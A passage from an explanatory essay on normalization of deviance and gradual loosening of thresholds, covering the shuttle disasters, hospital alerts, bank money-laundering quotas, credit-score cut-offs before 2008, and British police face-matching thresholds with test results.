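These explanations can overlap. NASA's tight budget is an example of Rasmussen's pressure toward efficiency, and Vaughan explains how engineers under that pressure could keep believing the shuttle was safe.

### Near misses

Vaughan's account depends on people being reassured when a departure does no harm. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared NASA's reasoning to "a kind of Russian roulette", in which each safe flight seemed to justify lowering the standard a little for the next.

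Experiments support this. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a failure, or a near miss, in which only luck prevented failure. Participants rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, but their ratings after a failure differed significantly. In a further experiment, the researchers gave two groups the same data about the chance of failure, but told only one group about earlier near misses. That group was more likely to choose the riskier option. Its members felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

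It can be reasonable to be reassured by a safe outcome, but one such outcome is very weak evidence. If the chance of losing a shuttle is 1%, it will survive a given flight 99% of the time, and if the chance is 10%, it will survive 90% of the time, so one safe return barely helps to tell these risks apart. Even NASA's 24 safe launches before Challenger didn't rule out a high risk. With a 12% chance of disaster on every launch, a run of 24 safe ones would still happen about one time in 20.

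The effect may depend on the setting. In an insurance experiment, *Near-losses in insurance markets* (Heinrich, Seifert and Then, 2019) found that near-losses changed how much insurance people bought and sold when the outcome also depended on what others did, but not how individuals valued it. A committee whose members watch one another for signs of worry might therefore respond differently from a person deciding alone.

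Staff who rely on an alert threshold have many chances to be falsely reassured. If a hospital raises its sepsis threshold and nobody dies that month, the staff may take this as evidence that the change was safe. But most of the patients who no longer trigger an alert did not have sepsis, and doctors will have caught some of those who did. The hospital should therefore expect a month without deaths whether or not the new threshold is a bad idea.

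### Hospitals

In 2010 the medical ethicist John Banja applied Vaughan's idea to health care. According to *Adverse Moral Selection* (2026), he argued that serious departures from standards can persist for years until staff no longer see them as wrong, and that the cause is typically pressure to perform and rarely malice.

Interviews with hospital staff provide examples. In *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out*, one interviewee recalled a clinician who had found the hospital's process for requesting blood for transfusion oddly loose compared with other places. The clinician said that after a while, people there just accept that this is how the process works. Staff in the study were often unsure about raising a concern when the problem seemed normal where they worked. Sometimes they also stayed silent because they feared the consequences, not because they believed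 the practice was fine.

This is good evidence that people get used to local practice, but it doesn't show that the practice had drifted. The hospital's transfusion process may have been equally loose from the start, and other hospitals may be needlessly strict. Somebody would need the hospital's earlier rules to establish drift and the patients' outcomes to establish harm.

Normalization of deviance suggests asking newcomers about drift, because they still remember another standard. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind* (2024) similarly proposes listening to patients to detect drift that staff may have stopped noticing. Patients could probably help detect false alarms and long waits, but they are less likely to know that an aid failed to flag them.

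### Is the concept any good?

Most of the evidence comes from disasters. Besides Zeebrugge, Rasmussen cites the chemical accidents at Bhopal and Flixborough and the nuclear accident at Chernobyl. In each case investigators knew the outcome and worked backwards, and with enough documents they were almost certain to find ignored warnings. *Rasmussen and practical drift* recounts that Dekker himself made this criticism in 2004, pointing out that there may be as many departures from procedure before safe outcomes as before accidents.

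If investigators found such departures before 95 of 100 accidents, but would also find them in 90 of 100 organizations that had no accident, the departures would be almost no help in identifying which organizations are in danger. Studying only the accidents would hide this. The managers made a similar mistake the night before the Challenger launch when they left out the flights without damage.

Another safety researcher, Erik Hollnagel, argued in 2009 that drift is normally "a drift to success", in which people gradually learn to handle situations that the rules did not foresee. This is often true. For example, staff at Memorial Sloan Kettering turned off certain pain alerts for the first days after surgery to correct a rule that ignored how patients normally feel then. Treating every departure from the original setting as a danger would have prevented this correction.

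The investigation of NASA's second shuttle disaster partly answers the hindsight objection. In 2003 Columbia broke up on its return to Earth because a piece of foam from the fuel tank had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had struck the shuttle on every mission, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance issue. *NASA Revisited* (Vaughan, 2006) reports that the accident board's investigators also examined other technical problems from the same period, which NASA had stopped launches to fix instead of normalizing them. This comparison is much better than studying the fatal problem alone, because the organization and its pressures were the same in both sets of cases. However, it covers only one agency, which had lost two shuttles.

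The Columbia accident is not a fully independent confirmation of Vaughan's theory, because the people who judged whether it fit had the theory in mind from early on. The chairman of the investigation board read Vaughan's book two weeks after the accident and recommended it to colleagues. Vaughan later joined the staff and wrote most of the chapter comparing the two disasters. The evidence about foam may well fit the theory. The book had also predicted another accident, but a risky program is likely to have one eventually.

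The theory is also hard to disprove, because almost any record that ends in disaster will fit at least one of its categories. Warnings that come and go count as mixed signals, rare ones as weak signals, and common ones as routine signals. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* turns Rasmussen's version into a computer simulation, which reproduces the drift he described. This shows that the idea is consistent, but not that real organizations behave that way. A better test would check a prediction that could fail, for example that teams loosen a standard more often after a harmless breach than teams with the same workload and no breach.

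Loose use of the term makes the problem worse. *Out of this world* (2025), an article about what surgeons can learn from NASA, describes normalization of deviance as how precarious practices become normal before they cause an obvious failure. That definition doesn't require identifying the standard the group departed from, so nearly any bad habit qualifies. The term has spread to AI in a similar way. In a December 2025 essay, the security researcher Johann Rehberger used it to argue that companies are coming to trust the output of language models because attacks have not yet done enough visible damage. His argument is plausible, and the near-miss experiments lend it some support, but it relies on analogy and examples. Measuring the change would require something like a record over time of which actions companies let their AI systems take without approval.

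### What carries over to thresholds

A threshold is a number, so software can record every change to it, which nobody could do for all the informal habits of a shuttle program. This removes some of the difficulty with hindsight. A researcher could collect the full history of settings from many banks or hospitals, including those where nothing went wrong, and examine how often thresholds moved, in which direction, and what reasons people gave.

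An organization can record its error rates accurately and still let them drift. NASA had precise measurements of its O-rings and still lost Challenger, partly because reviewers compared new damage with recent damage instead of with the original standard. Suppose a hospital sets a limit of 5% on misses, and each quarter the committee accepts a rate one tenth higher than the last. The first step, from 5% to 5.5%, seems trivial, but after ten quarters the rate is about 13%. A rule requiring an investigation whenever the rate rose by more than a fifth in one quarter would never have been triggered.

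The standards themselves also differ. NASA's original standard was zero damage, so any burn was a departure from it. No threshold can guarantee zero errors, and an organization that never wrote down an acceptable error rate has no standard of its own to depart from. Its misses may double without any normalization of deviance, so Rasmussen's account is probably more useful there than Vaughan's.

A loose threshold for detecting fraud or money laundering could last much longer than the acceptance of the shuttle's seals did, because missed cases may never cause an obvious disaster that settles the argument. The burden of proof can also shift. Vaughan notes that before both shuttle accidents, managers asked worried engineers to prove that flying was unsafe, when the normal rule was to prove that it was safe. An analyst who wants to restore an old threshold could similarly have to prove that the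 new one is too loose, which would require evidence about unflagged cases that the organization may have stopped collecting.

A log of threshold changes can help to identify drift, but it doesn't record what people thought about the changes. To call the drift normalization of deviance, a researcher also needs minutes, messages or interviews showing that the staff had come to see the looser threshold as acceptable.

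### Testing the definition on two banks

U.S. Bank is an imperfect example of normalization of deviance. Its quota for money-laundering alerts fell over several years and became a routine part of the program, but some of the people involved had not come to see the misses as acceptable. After the bank's own tests showed what the limits caused it to miss, the officer in charge asked for more staff, and members of the committee that set the thresholds wanted to lower them.

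The concealment counts even more strongly against the label, because people don't usually hide what they think is normal. In *System Effects*, Vaughan distinguishes structural secrecy from individual secrecy, in which people try to keep bad news from their superiors. She rejects individual secrecy as an explanation for the shuttle disasters because everyone at NASA knew about the O-rings and the foam, and what mattered was how they judged the risk. At U.S. Bank, by contrast, people kept the staff shortage out of the minutes and did not tell the regulator that it determined the limits.

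A group could find a practice acceptable and still hide it from outsiders who would not, so normalization of deviance might describe the early years, when the quota was falling and nobody had yet tested what it missed. Rasmussen's account fits those years at least as well, since the bank was growing and trying to save on staff. Misconduct is the better explanation from the first bad test results onward.

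TD Bank may fit Vaughan's idea more closely, at least in one respect. Its boards kept receiving reports that showed the alert teams in "red" status. A warning that appears in every report is a good example of a routine signal, and directors could have come to see red as normal. But this is a guess about what they thought. They may have understood the warning and decided not to pay for more staff, in which case the bank's flat budgets would explain the backlogs just as well.

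## Credit scoring and the pressure to lend more

At U.S. Bank and TD Bank, the pressure to tolerate more misses came from the cost of staff. In lending it comes mainly from revenue, because a lender earns nothing from an applicant it refuses. A higher credit score usually means a safer borrower, whereas a higher fraud or sepsis score means greater risk, so lenders refuse applicants who score below the cut-off. Lowering the cut-off means accepting more misses (borrowers who default) in exchange for fewer false positives (refused applicants who would have repaid).

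### The lender's break-even

Suppose a lender earns 400 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses 4,000 on one that goes bad. If an applicant has probability *p* of defaulting, the lender breaks even when

(1 − *p*) × 400 = *p* × 4,000

which gives *p* = 400 ÷ 4,400, or 9.1%. This is the cost rule again, with 400 as the cost of refusing a good borrower and 4,000 as the cost of accepting a bad one. The lender should put its cut-off at the score where about 9.1% of applicants would default. Its own records cover only people it accepted, so it may need reject inference to find that score.

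If the lender lowers its estimate of the loss to 3,000, perhaps because house prices have risen and it expects to recover more by selling a defaulter's home, the break-even rises to 400 ÷ 3,400, or 11.8%. The lender then starts to approve people it used to refuse. If the true loss is still 4,000, the riskiest of these new borrowers will cost it about 118 each on average. Getting this estimate wrong is dangerous because a fall in house prices makes each default more expensive and also tends to cause more defaults.

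Charging riskier borrowers more also raises the break-even default risk. If a higher interest rate increased the profit on a good loan to 600, the lender could accept a default risk of up to 13%. But the higher rate may change who takes the loan. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) assumes that safer borrowers have better offers elsewhere and turn down expensive loans, leaving the lender with a riskier group than it priced for.

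A lender's cut-off also depends on its funding. A lender with money for only 500 loans a month may have to set its cut-off well above the break-even score, and can lower it when investors offer more. A lender that sells its loans may bear little of the loss from defaults. If it kept the full profit of 400 but bore only a tenth of each 4,000 loss, it would break even at a default risk of 50%. Investors therefore have good reason to set rules about which loans they will buy.

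### Growth targets and overrides

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, an American bank regulator, has a chapter in its manual for examiners on how card lenders choose cut-offs. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), whose text dates from 2007, says managers weigh the extra revenue from a higher approval rate against the extra bad loans. It treats lowering the cut-off and accepting higher losses in order to grow as an ordinary business choice. When a model becomes less accurate, one of the most common responses is to adjust the cut-off to keep losses at a target rate.

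A lender can meet a target for its average loss while still making unprofitable loans. Suppose it has 900 borrowers with a 3% default rate and, under pressure to approve more people, adds 100 with a 15% rate. The overall default rate rises only to 4.2%, far below the 9.1% break-even rate. But the extra loans lose 260 each on average, so total profit falls by 26,000.

Fast growth can hide the effect of a lower cut-off, because new loans have had little time to go bad. Suppose a lender makes 1,000 loans a year, of which 2% default in their first year and 4% in their second. In an ordinary year, 60 of the 2,000 loans from the past two years default, or 3%. The lender then lowers its cut-off and makes 3,000 loans, of which 2.5% default in their first year. That year 115 of 4,000 loans default, or 2.9%. The overall default rate has fallen even though the new loans are worse. Comparing loans of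 the same age would show that first-year defaults rose from 2% to 2.5%.

Staff can also override the cut-off in individual cases, either by approving somebody who scored below it (a low-side override) or by refusing somebody who scored above it (a high-side override). Some lenders set a band of scores in which staff decide every case by hand. Overrides can correct errors when a loan officer knows something the score leaves out, such as a new job. But low-side overrides also let a lender accept more misses without changing its written cut-off. If 2,000 applicants a month score below the cut-off, and staff approve 5% of them one year and 15% the next, low-side overrides rise from 100 a month to 300.

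The FDIC expects banks to track how overrides perform. This is easier for low-side overrides, because a bank can compare defaults among those borrowers with defaults among borrowers who scored just above the cut-off. Applicants refused by a high-side override leave no repayment record. According to BankersOnline, a website for bank staff, people in the industry said that some federal examiners looked for possible discrimination when a lender overrode more than 10% of scores. The examiners' written procedures did not include this figure.

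### Defaults on either side of 620

The best-known evidence about careless lending before the 2008 financial crisis concerns a credit-score cut-off that stayed the same. In the mid-1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy American mortgages, advised lenders to be cautious about borrowers with FICO scores below 620. FICO, the most widely used American credit score, ranks people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on a debt within two years.

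Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues used this cut-off as a natural experiment in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (2007; final version 2010). A borrower who scores 621 is almost exactly as risky as one who scores 619, but they argued that investors were more willing to buy loans at 620 and above. A lender was therefore more likely to be stuck with a loan at 619, and would have more reason to check things that investors never saw, such as the borrower's job security.

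"Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?" covers more than a million subprime home loans (loans to riskier borrowers) from 2001 to 2006, all of them securitized, meaning bundled into securities and sold to investors. Among loans with little or no proof of income, about twice as many went to borrowers with credit scores just above 620 as to those just below. The loans just above 620 defaulted more often within two years, by about 0.5 to 1 percentage point, even though they should have been slightly safer. With an average default rate of about 5%, that is a relative difference of 10% to 25%. Interest rates and loan sizes relative to the home's value were nearly the same on both sides.

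For loans with full proof of income, the number of loans jumped at a credit score of 600 instead, with no jump in defaults. This fits the theory, because full documentation leaves less for a loan officer to find out.

In *Securitization and Moral Hazard* (2014), Bubb and Kaufman agree that lenders checked borrowers with credit scores above 620 less carefully, but they attribute this to instructions about how closely to check. In 1995 Freddie Mac told lenders to give borrowers above 660 a basic review, those from 620 to 660 a comprehensive one, and those below 620 a particularly detailed one. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac then built the cut-offs into software that most lenders used. The software was more likely to refer an applicant at 619 to a human underwriter than one at 620.

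Bubb and Kaufman also show why such a rule can be sensible. Take the lender with a profit of 400 and a loss of 4,000, and suppose a detailed check costs 100 and catches half of the people who would default. The expected profit on an applicant is then

without a check: 400 − 4,400 × *p*

with a check: 300 − 2,400 × *p*

The check is worth its cost when the default risk is above 5%, and it makes lending profitable up to a risk of 12.5% instead of 9.1%. So the lender should approve people below 5% unchecked, check those from 5% to 12.5%, and refuse the rest. Under this policy, unchecked borrowers just below the 5% line default almost twice as often as checked borrowers just above it (about 5% compared with 2.6%), even though their scores are slightly better and the lender has not been careless.

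To tell the two theories apart, Bubb and Kaufman used data that included loans lenders had kept. Among ordinary-sized mortgages from 2003 to 2007, the default rate within three years jumped by 3.3 percentage points at a credit score of 620, from a base of about 23%. The share of loans that lenders sold hardly changed there, and if anything fell slightly. If the chance of selling a loan was the same for borrowers on both sides of 620, it can't explain why lenders treated them differently.

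In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) argue that selling loans did affect how lenders checked borrowers for subprime loans with little proof of income, through both the share of loans sold and the time it took to sell them. Bubb and Kaufman had answered an earlier version of this reply in *Further Investigations into the Origin of Credit Score Cutoff Rules* (2011). They point out that the jump at 620 kept growing until at least 2010, although private investors had almost stopped buying such loans in 2008. In data from one lender, the share of loans sold rose by only 1.7 percentage points at 620, while the default rate rose by 10 points. That increase in defaults seems far too large to be explained by such a small increase in sales.

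The two sides also disagree about the evidence from laws against predatory lending in Georgia and New Jersey. Keys and colleagues found that the gap in defaults shrank while these laws made loans harder to sell, and returned after the states relaxed them. Bubb and Kaufman reply that the laws also restricted risky lending directly, so the gap could have shrunk under either theory.

Bubb and Kaufman have the better evidence on the origin of the 620 rule. But the data can't show whether selling loans made lenders careless in general. Lenders sold 91% of the ordinary-sized mortgages in Bubb and Kaufman's sample. If selling loans had led them to check all borrowers less, defaults would have risen on both sides of 620 without creating a jump there.

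### A score that came to mean less

A cut-off can stay the same while the borrowers above it become riskier. Suppose 100 applicants have the same score and 10 of them would default. Loan officers interview them all and turn away five of the 10 who would default, so five of the 95 borrowers default, or 5.3%. A model trained on these loans estimates a 5.3% risk for that score. If the lender then stops the interviews, the actual risk rises to 10%, above the 9.1% break-even rate, but the model still recommends approval.

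Rajan and colleagues argue that something like this happened to subprime mortgages. They trained a default model on loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders sold fewer of their loans, and used it to predict defaults on later ones. The model predicted that about 6% of loans made in 2004 would default within two years, but 13.9% did. The gap grew to 14.7 percentage points for loans made in 2005 and 25.5 for 2006. In a similar test within the earlier period, on loans with little proof of income, the predictions for 1999 and 2000 were about right on average.

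Interest rates changed in a way that fits this account. In 1997 the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates. By 2006 they explained almost 50%, which suggests that lenders were relying less on other information. The version published in 2015 adds that lenders had an incentive to make loans that looked good on the measures reported to investors, even if other facts about the borrower were worse.

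The model predicted too few defaults even on loans made from 2001 to 2004, when house prices were still rising. Falling prices are an alternative explanation for its errors on loans made in 2005 and 2006. About half of the error remained when the researchers retrained the model every year and accounted for house prices. These results are good evidence that the same score came to mean a higher risk, but weaker evidence that selling loans was the cause, because nobody could observe the information that lenders supposedly stopped collecting.

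Retraining the model every year reduced the error but still left a gap of 8.3 percentage points for 2005 loans and 15.1 for 2006 loans. Loans take time to default, so even an updated model partly reflects how lenders behaved a few years earlier.

### Refusals during the boom

*Credit Booms and Lending Standards* (Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven, 2009) examined how often lenders refused mortgages, using more than 50 million applications in 387 American metropolitan areas from 2000 to 2006. When the number of applications in an area rose by one standard deviation, subprime lenders' refusal rate fell by about 4 percentage points. A one-standard-deviation rise in the number of competing lenders reduced it by about 3 points. Lenders to safer borrowers showed neither effect.

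New competitors seem to have put pressure on existing subprime lenders, which refused fewer people as the newcomers' share of applications grew. The newcomers could also borrow more cheaply, at about 2.7% compared with 2.9% for existing lenders. This loosening under competitive pressure fits Rasmussen's account of drift.

A lower refusal rate could mean that lenders had moved their cut-offs, that staff made more overrides, or that better applicants were applying. The records contain no credit scores, so the researchers could not completely rule out the last possibility. When they adjusted for applicants' income and other characteristics, by training a model on lenders' decisions in 2000 and comparing its predictions with later decisions, the result was much the same. Late payments then rose faster in the areas where refusals had fallen most, which is hard to explain if applicants had improved.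 In the version published in 2012, the researchers found that lenders in fast-growing areas gave less weight to the size of the loan relative to the applicant's income, which would loosen the rules even if the credit-score cut-off stayed the same.

These refusal rates come closest, among the pre-2008 evidence, to showing a change in the cut-off score. The failed default models show that scores became worse at predicting default. Both describe whole markets, so neither can show that a particular lender gradually loosened its standards.

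### Fannie Mae drops its minimum score

In the 1990s, a credit score of 620 was a signal for closer checking, and Fannie Mae told lenders that it set no minimum score. Fannie Mae introduced a minimum in 2008, and by 2025 a single borrower needed a score of at least 620 for a loan to pass through its automated system, Desktop Underwriter. It removed this requirement for loan files created on or after November 16, 2025, according to *Fannie Mae updates Selling Guide, removes minimum credit score* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick.

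Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter Credit Risk Assessment Updates* explains that the company's own risk model now sets the minimum standard. The model uses a borrower's credit history, including rent payments, along with savings, debts and facts about the property. Fannie Mae says the old minimum did not help it assess risk, and expects the change to have a negligible effect on the number of approvals.

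This is a single documented change, and whether it loosened the limit on bad loans depends on how many applicants with scores below 620 Fannie Mae now approves and how many of them default. The company's forecast is plausible if its model was already rejecting most of these applicants. But outsiders can't check the new standard as easily as the old one, which was a published minimum score. The threshold is now inside a proprietary model, where a change could go unnoticed.

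Fannie Mae buys loans instead of making them, and it does not say whether its model uses machine learning. Lenders that do use machine learning rarely publish their cut-offs, so there is little public evidence of how they set or change them. In principle, a model that estimates each applicant's default risk suits the break-even rule better than a fixed score does, provided its estimates are calibrated. But retraining such a model can change who gets a loan even if the cut-off stays the same. If a model retrained on a few good years lowers its estimate of default risk for a group of applicants from 10% to 8%, a lender with a 9.1% limit will start to approve them all. The new approvals are justified if the group has become safer, but the lower estimate may only reflect luck in those years.

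### When lending more is right

At a break-even default rate of 9.1%, ten out of every eleven applicants at the cut-off would repay. A lender that sets its cut-off too strictly therefore turns away mostly good borrowers, and the random approvals at Monedo, described earlier, suggest that real lenders refuse many people who would have repaid. A lender is right to loosen its limit on misses when it finds that it has overestimated its losses, or when better information shows that a group of applicants is safer than it thought.

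The break-even also leaves out the borrower's gains and losses. Suppose a loan is worth 600 to a borrower who repays it, and defaulting does the borrower 2,000 of harm. For lender and borrower together, a good loan is then worth 1,000 and a bad one loses 6,000, so the break-even rises to 14.3% and the lender's cut-off is too strict. If defaulting does 10,000 of harm, because the borrower loses a home, the break-even falls to 6.7% and the lender's cut-off is too loose. Anyone who argues for more approvals for the borrowers' sake therefore needs to know how much default harms them.

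Looser lending can benefit lenders and borrowers overall and still raise the risk of a financial crisis. Dell’Ariccia and colleagues describe a theory in which each bank knows only its own past customers. In quiet times, an unfamiliar applicant may well be someone another bank has refused, so checking is worthwhile. In a boom, many unfamiliar applicants are new borrowers, and banks may do better to save the cost of checking and lend to everyone. In the theory, this maximizes the combined gains of banks and borrowers, but it leaves banks with worse loans and makes a crisis more likely. Much of the cost of a crisis would fall on people who neither made nor took out the loans.

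A lender can test a looser cut-off before adopting it. The FDIC describes card lenders that try a new strategy on some accounts while keeping the old one for the rest. The lender with a 9.1% limit could do the same by approving a random half of the applicants whose estimated risk is between 9.1% and 11.8%, and checking whether a bad loan really costs it 3,000. But if house prices rose during the test, the results could easily support the lower figure, and the lender would learn what a default costs in a falling market only after making the loans.

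## Police predictions and face matches

A stricter threshold gives police fewer leads, so forces have a reason to prefer a loose one even though it earns them no money. British police chiefs faced this trade-off with face-matching software in 2024, and their decision is the best-documented change to a police threshold. Other police software predicts where crime will happen or who will be involved.

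### Predicting places and people

A place-based tool turns past crime reports into a list of locations to patrol. PredPol, whose algorithm featured in the Oakland simulations, sold such forecasts daily and renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. The number of places officers can visit in a shift limits the length of the list, and the highest-scoring places go on it even if the chance of a crime there is tiny.

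Such predictions are hard to test because, if officers patrol a predicted place and no crime happens, the prediction may have been wrong or the patrol may have deterred someone. The Markup, a news organization that investigates technology, needed records of where officers had gone so it could exclude those places. Only Plainfield, New Jersey, supplied enough, according to The Markup's *How we assessed the accuracy of predictive policing software* (2023). One other jurisdiction sent two days' worth, and the rest said they had no such records or that the records were not public.

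The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), copublished with Wired, found that fewer than 100 of 23,631 predictions for Plainfield between February and December 2018 matched a later reported crime of the predicted type. The positive predictive value was below 0.5% overall, 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults, and 0.1% for burglaries.

These figures are very low, but they don't show whether the software beat random guessing. In a town with 500 patrol-sized locations and one burglary every two days, a location picked at random would have a burglary on 0.1% of days, so the software would be no better than chance. With one burglary every ten days, random picks would succeed 0.02% of the time, and the software would be five times better than chance. Even then, officers would visit about 1,000 places for each burglary. The test may also understate the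 software's accuracy a little, because The Markup had to leave out the places officers visited, and officers may have chosen the most promising ones.

The Chicago police department's Strategic Subject List was a person-based tool that ranked people by their estimated risk of being involved in a shooting. An early version relied on whether police had arrested them alongside someone who later became a homicide victim. A police commander went to Robert McDaniel's home in 2013 because he was on the list. Researchers at the RAND Corporation later compared the roughly 400 people on it with similar people who were not. Those on the list were neither more nor less likely to be shot, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Detectives may have used the list to look for suspects, in which case the arrests would be poor evidence that the ranking was accurate.

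Neither department seems to have published an acceptable error rate before it started using its tool, so there was no standard to judge the results against. A department could have set one fairly easily. Plainfield, for example, could have required the places its software listed to have at least five times as much crime as places picked at random, and dropped the software if it fell short in a trial year.

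Chicago stopped using its list in 2019, and Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban doesn't cover forecasts about places.

### The threshold that rose for a month

British police forces look for unknown suspects in the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs. An officer submits a still image, perhaps from a security camera or a phone, and software made by the company Cognitec compares it with the photographs. The software's two main settings are the maximum number of candidates it can return and the similarity score a candidate must pass. A false positive is a returned candidate who is not the person in the image. A miss is a search that fails to return the right person even though the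 database holds their photograph. Forces run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to *Summary* (2025), a report by the Home Office, the British interior ministry, on how the software performed in tests.

Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* draws on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces. In September 2024, the council learned of tests by the National Physical Laboratory in which the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and anyone aged 40 or under. The council ordered a higher threshold, at which the bias was much smaller. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the order the following month.

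The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that meant 3,500 searches with a possible match instead of 14,000. According to the council's documents, the change greatly reduced bias but had a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Police forces complained that a previously effective tactic now produced little of use.

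The council could have expected some bias. The Home Office had updated the software in 2021. When it tested the software the next year, it found seven times as many correct matches as before, but also more false positives for women than for men and uneven results across racial groups.

The reversal was a single documented loosening that accepted more false positives in return for more leads. Pete Fussey, a professor and former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, called convenience "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". His criticism is fair if the leads lost under the higher threshold were mostly wrong. If many of them pointed to the right person, the higher threshold left crimes unsolved, which is much more serious than inconvenience. The passages that Wilding and Boffey quote from the documents do not indicate which was the case.

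Police were still under pressure to search in 2025, when the inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" face searches and to check images against the available databases before closing any investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. According to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face-comparison software, the inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, with at least one possible match in 74% of them. If that percentage measures the same thing as the 56% in 2024, possible matches have become considerably more common. A lower threshold could explain the rise, but so could more photographs in the database or clearer images. The Home Office and the council have refused to disclose the current threshold, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

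### What the laboratory measured

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (December 2025) gives the full test results. The laboratory searched for 401 volunteers, from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets, in a database of about 180,000 real custody images. For 3,513 searches, the database also held a photograph of the volunteer. For another 3,914 it did not, so any candidate above the threshold was a false positive.

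| Threshold | Searches that found the right person | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

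The false positive columns show, for each demographic group, how often a search returned someone when the person in the submitted image was not in the database. At 0.8, about one in ten of these searches using a Black woman's photograph returned a wrong candidate.

Wilding and Boffey report that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women at certain settings. This matches the results at the 0.8 setting, where the rates were 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for white women. The exact ratio is unreliable because it depends on very few errors among white women. The rate for Black women is also imprecise, with a plausible range of roughly 5% to 15%, but chance can't explain a difference this large.

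The ratio is also a bad guide to which threshold is fairest. At 0.7, the false positive rate was 71.6% for Black women and 14.9% for white women. The ratio was about 5, down from about 100 at 0.8, but the gap between the two rates had grown from about 10 percentage points to about 57. A force could therefore report a smaller ratio by lowering its threshold, even though it would make more mistakes about everyone.

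The table shows how the trade-off changes as the threshold rises. In 1,000 searches for people who are in the database and 1,000 for people who are not, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 loses 16 correct matches and avoids 25 false positives. Raising it to 0.90 loses 55 more correct matches and avoids only two more false positives. On these images, 0.85 looks like a sensible compromise. The laboratory found that the remaining differences in false positives between groups at that threshold were not statistically significant, but with so few errors, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

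Raising the threshold to 0.9, the highest tested, removed the inequality in false positives but not in misses. At that setting, the software failed to find the right person in 13% of searches for Black volunteers, 9% for white volunteers and 2% for Asian volunteers. These misses matter to crime victims because they can leave the offender unidentified.

A false positive harms somebody whose old custody photograph happens to look like the person in the submitted image, usually someone of the same sex and ethnic group. The laboratory therefore also estimated who would be wrongly returned if the people in the submitted images had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as people arrested in England and Wales. Based on its arrest figures, about 7% of the images would show Asian men and 69% white men. At a threshold of 0.7, Asian men would make up 27% of the people wrongly returned as the top candidate,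 and white men 29%.

The mix of images police submit can affect who is wrongly matched more than the software's bias does. At the same threshold, Black women were 37% of wrong top candidates when every group appeared equally often in the submitted images, but 9% when groups appeared in proportion to their share of arrests. A force that searches for one group more often will produce more false positives in that group even with an unbiased algorithm.

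The Home Office reports that, at the setting police use, the software returns the right person in over 99% of searches, provided that person is in the database. Based on the laboratory's table, that rate implies a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, which is in the range where the groups differ most clearly.

### How many lost matches were right

The laboratory's results can't be applied directly to the 2024 decision, for two reasons, one favoring a lower threshold and the other a higher one. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well framed, while police often have a blurred still from a shop camera. Poor images should lower the scores of correct matches, so a high threshold would miss more of them than it did in the test. The real database is also about 100 times as large as the one in the test, so each search has many more chances to return a stranger who looks similar, and false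 positives should be more common at any given threshold.

The share of searches that return a possible match depends on how often the person is in the database at all. If that share is *m*, then

searches with a possible match = *m* × sensitivity + (1 − *m*) × false positive rate

The police figures, 56% before the change and 14% after it, are consistent with very different values of *m*. The table shows two extreme cases for 100 searches.

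| | Lost matches mostly wrong | Lost matches mostly right |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for someone in the database | 15 | 56 |
| Lower threshold: right person returned | 15 | 56 |
| Lower threshold: only wrong people returned | 41 | 0 |
| Higher threshold: right person returned | 14 | 14 |
| Higher threshold: only wrong people returned | 0 | 0 |
| Correct matches lost by raising the threshold | 1 | 42 |

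In the first case, the forces were complaining about losing false leads, and the higher threshold was clearly an improvement. In the second, it hid three quarters of the suspects the software could have identified.

The first case is probably closer to the truth. The second would require sensitivity to fall to 25%, but the laboratory measured at least 80% for every group at every threshold it reported. Figures from Scotland also suggest that few possible matches help police. Police Scotland got 57 positive leads from 3,813 searches of the national database, or 1.5%, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*. This is only a loose comparison, because Scottish officers may submit different images, and a correct match doesn't always give police a lead they can use. Real images are also poor enough that the higher threshold could have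 lost far more than one correct match in 15.

The police chiefs could have estimated how many correct matches the higher threshold lost before they reversed the order. They could have taken a few hundred cases that police had solved without a face search and in which the culprit's photograph was in the database, run searches at both thresholds, and counted how often the right person appeared only at the lower one. Cases solved with a face search would have to be excluded because they would contain only suspects the software had already found. If the higher threshold missed the right person in 20 of 200 cases that the lower one caught, it would be losing about 10% of correct matches, which the chiefs could have weighed against the fall in false positives.

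### Is a match only a lead?

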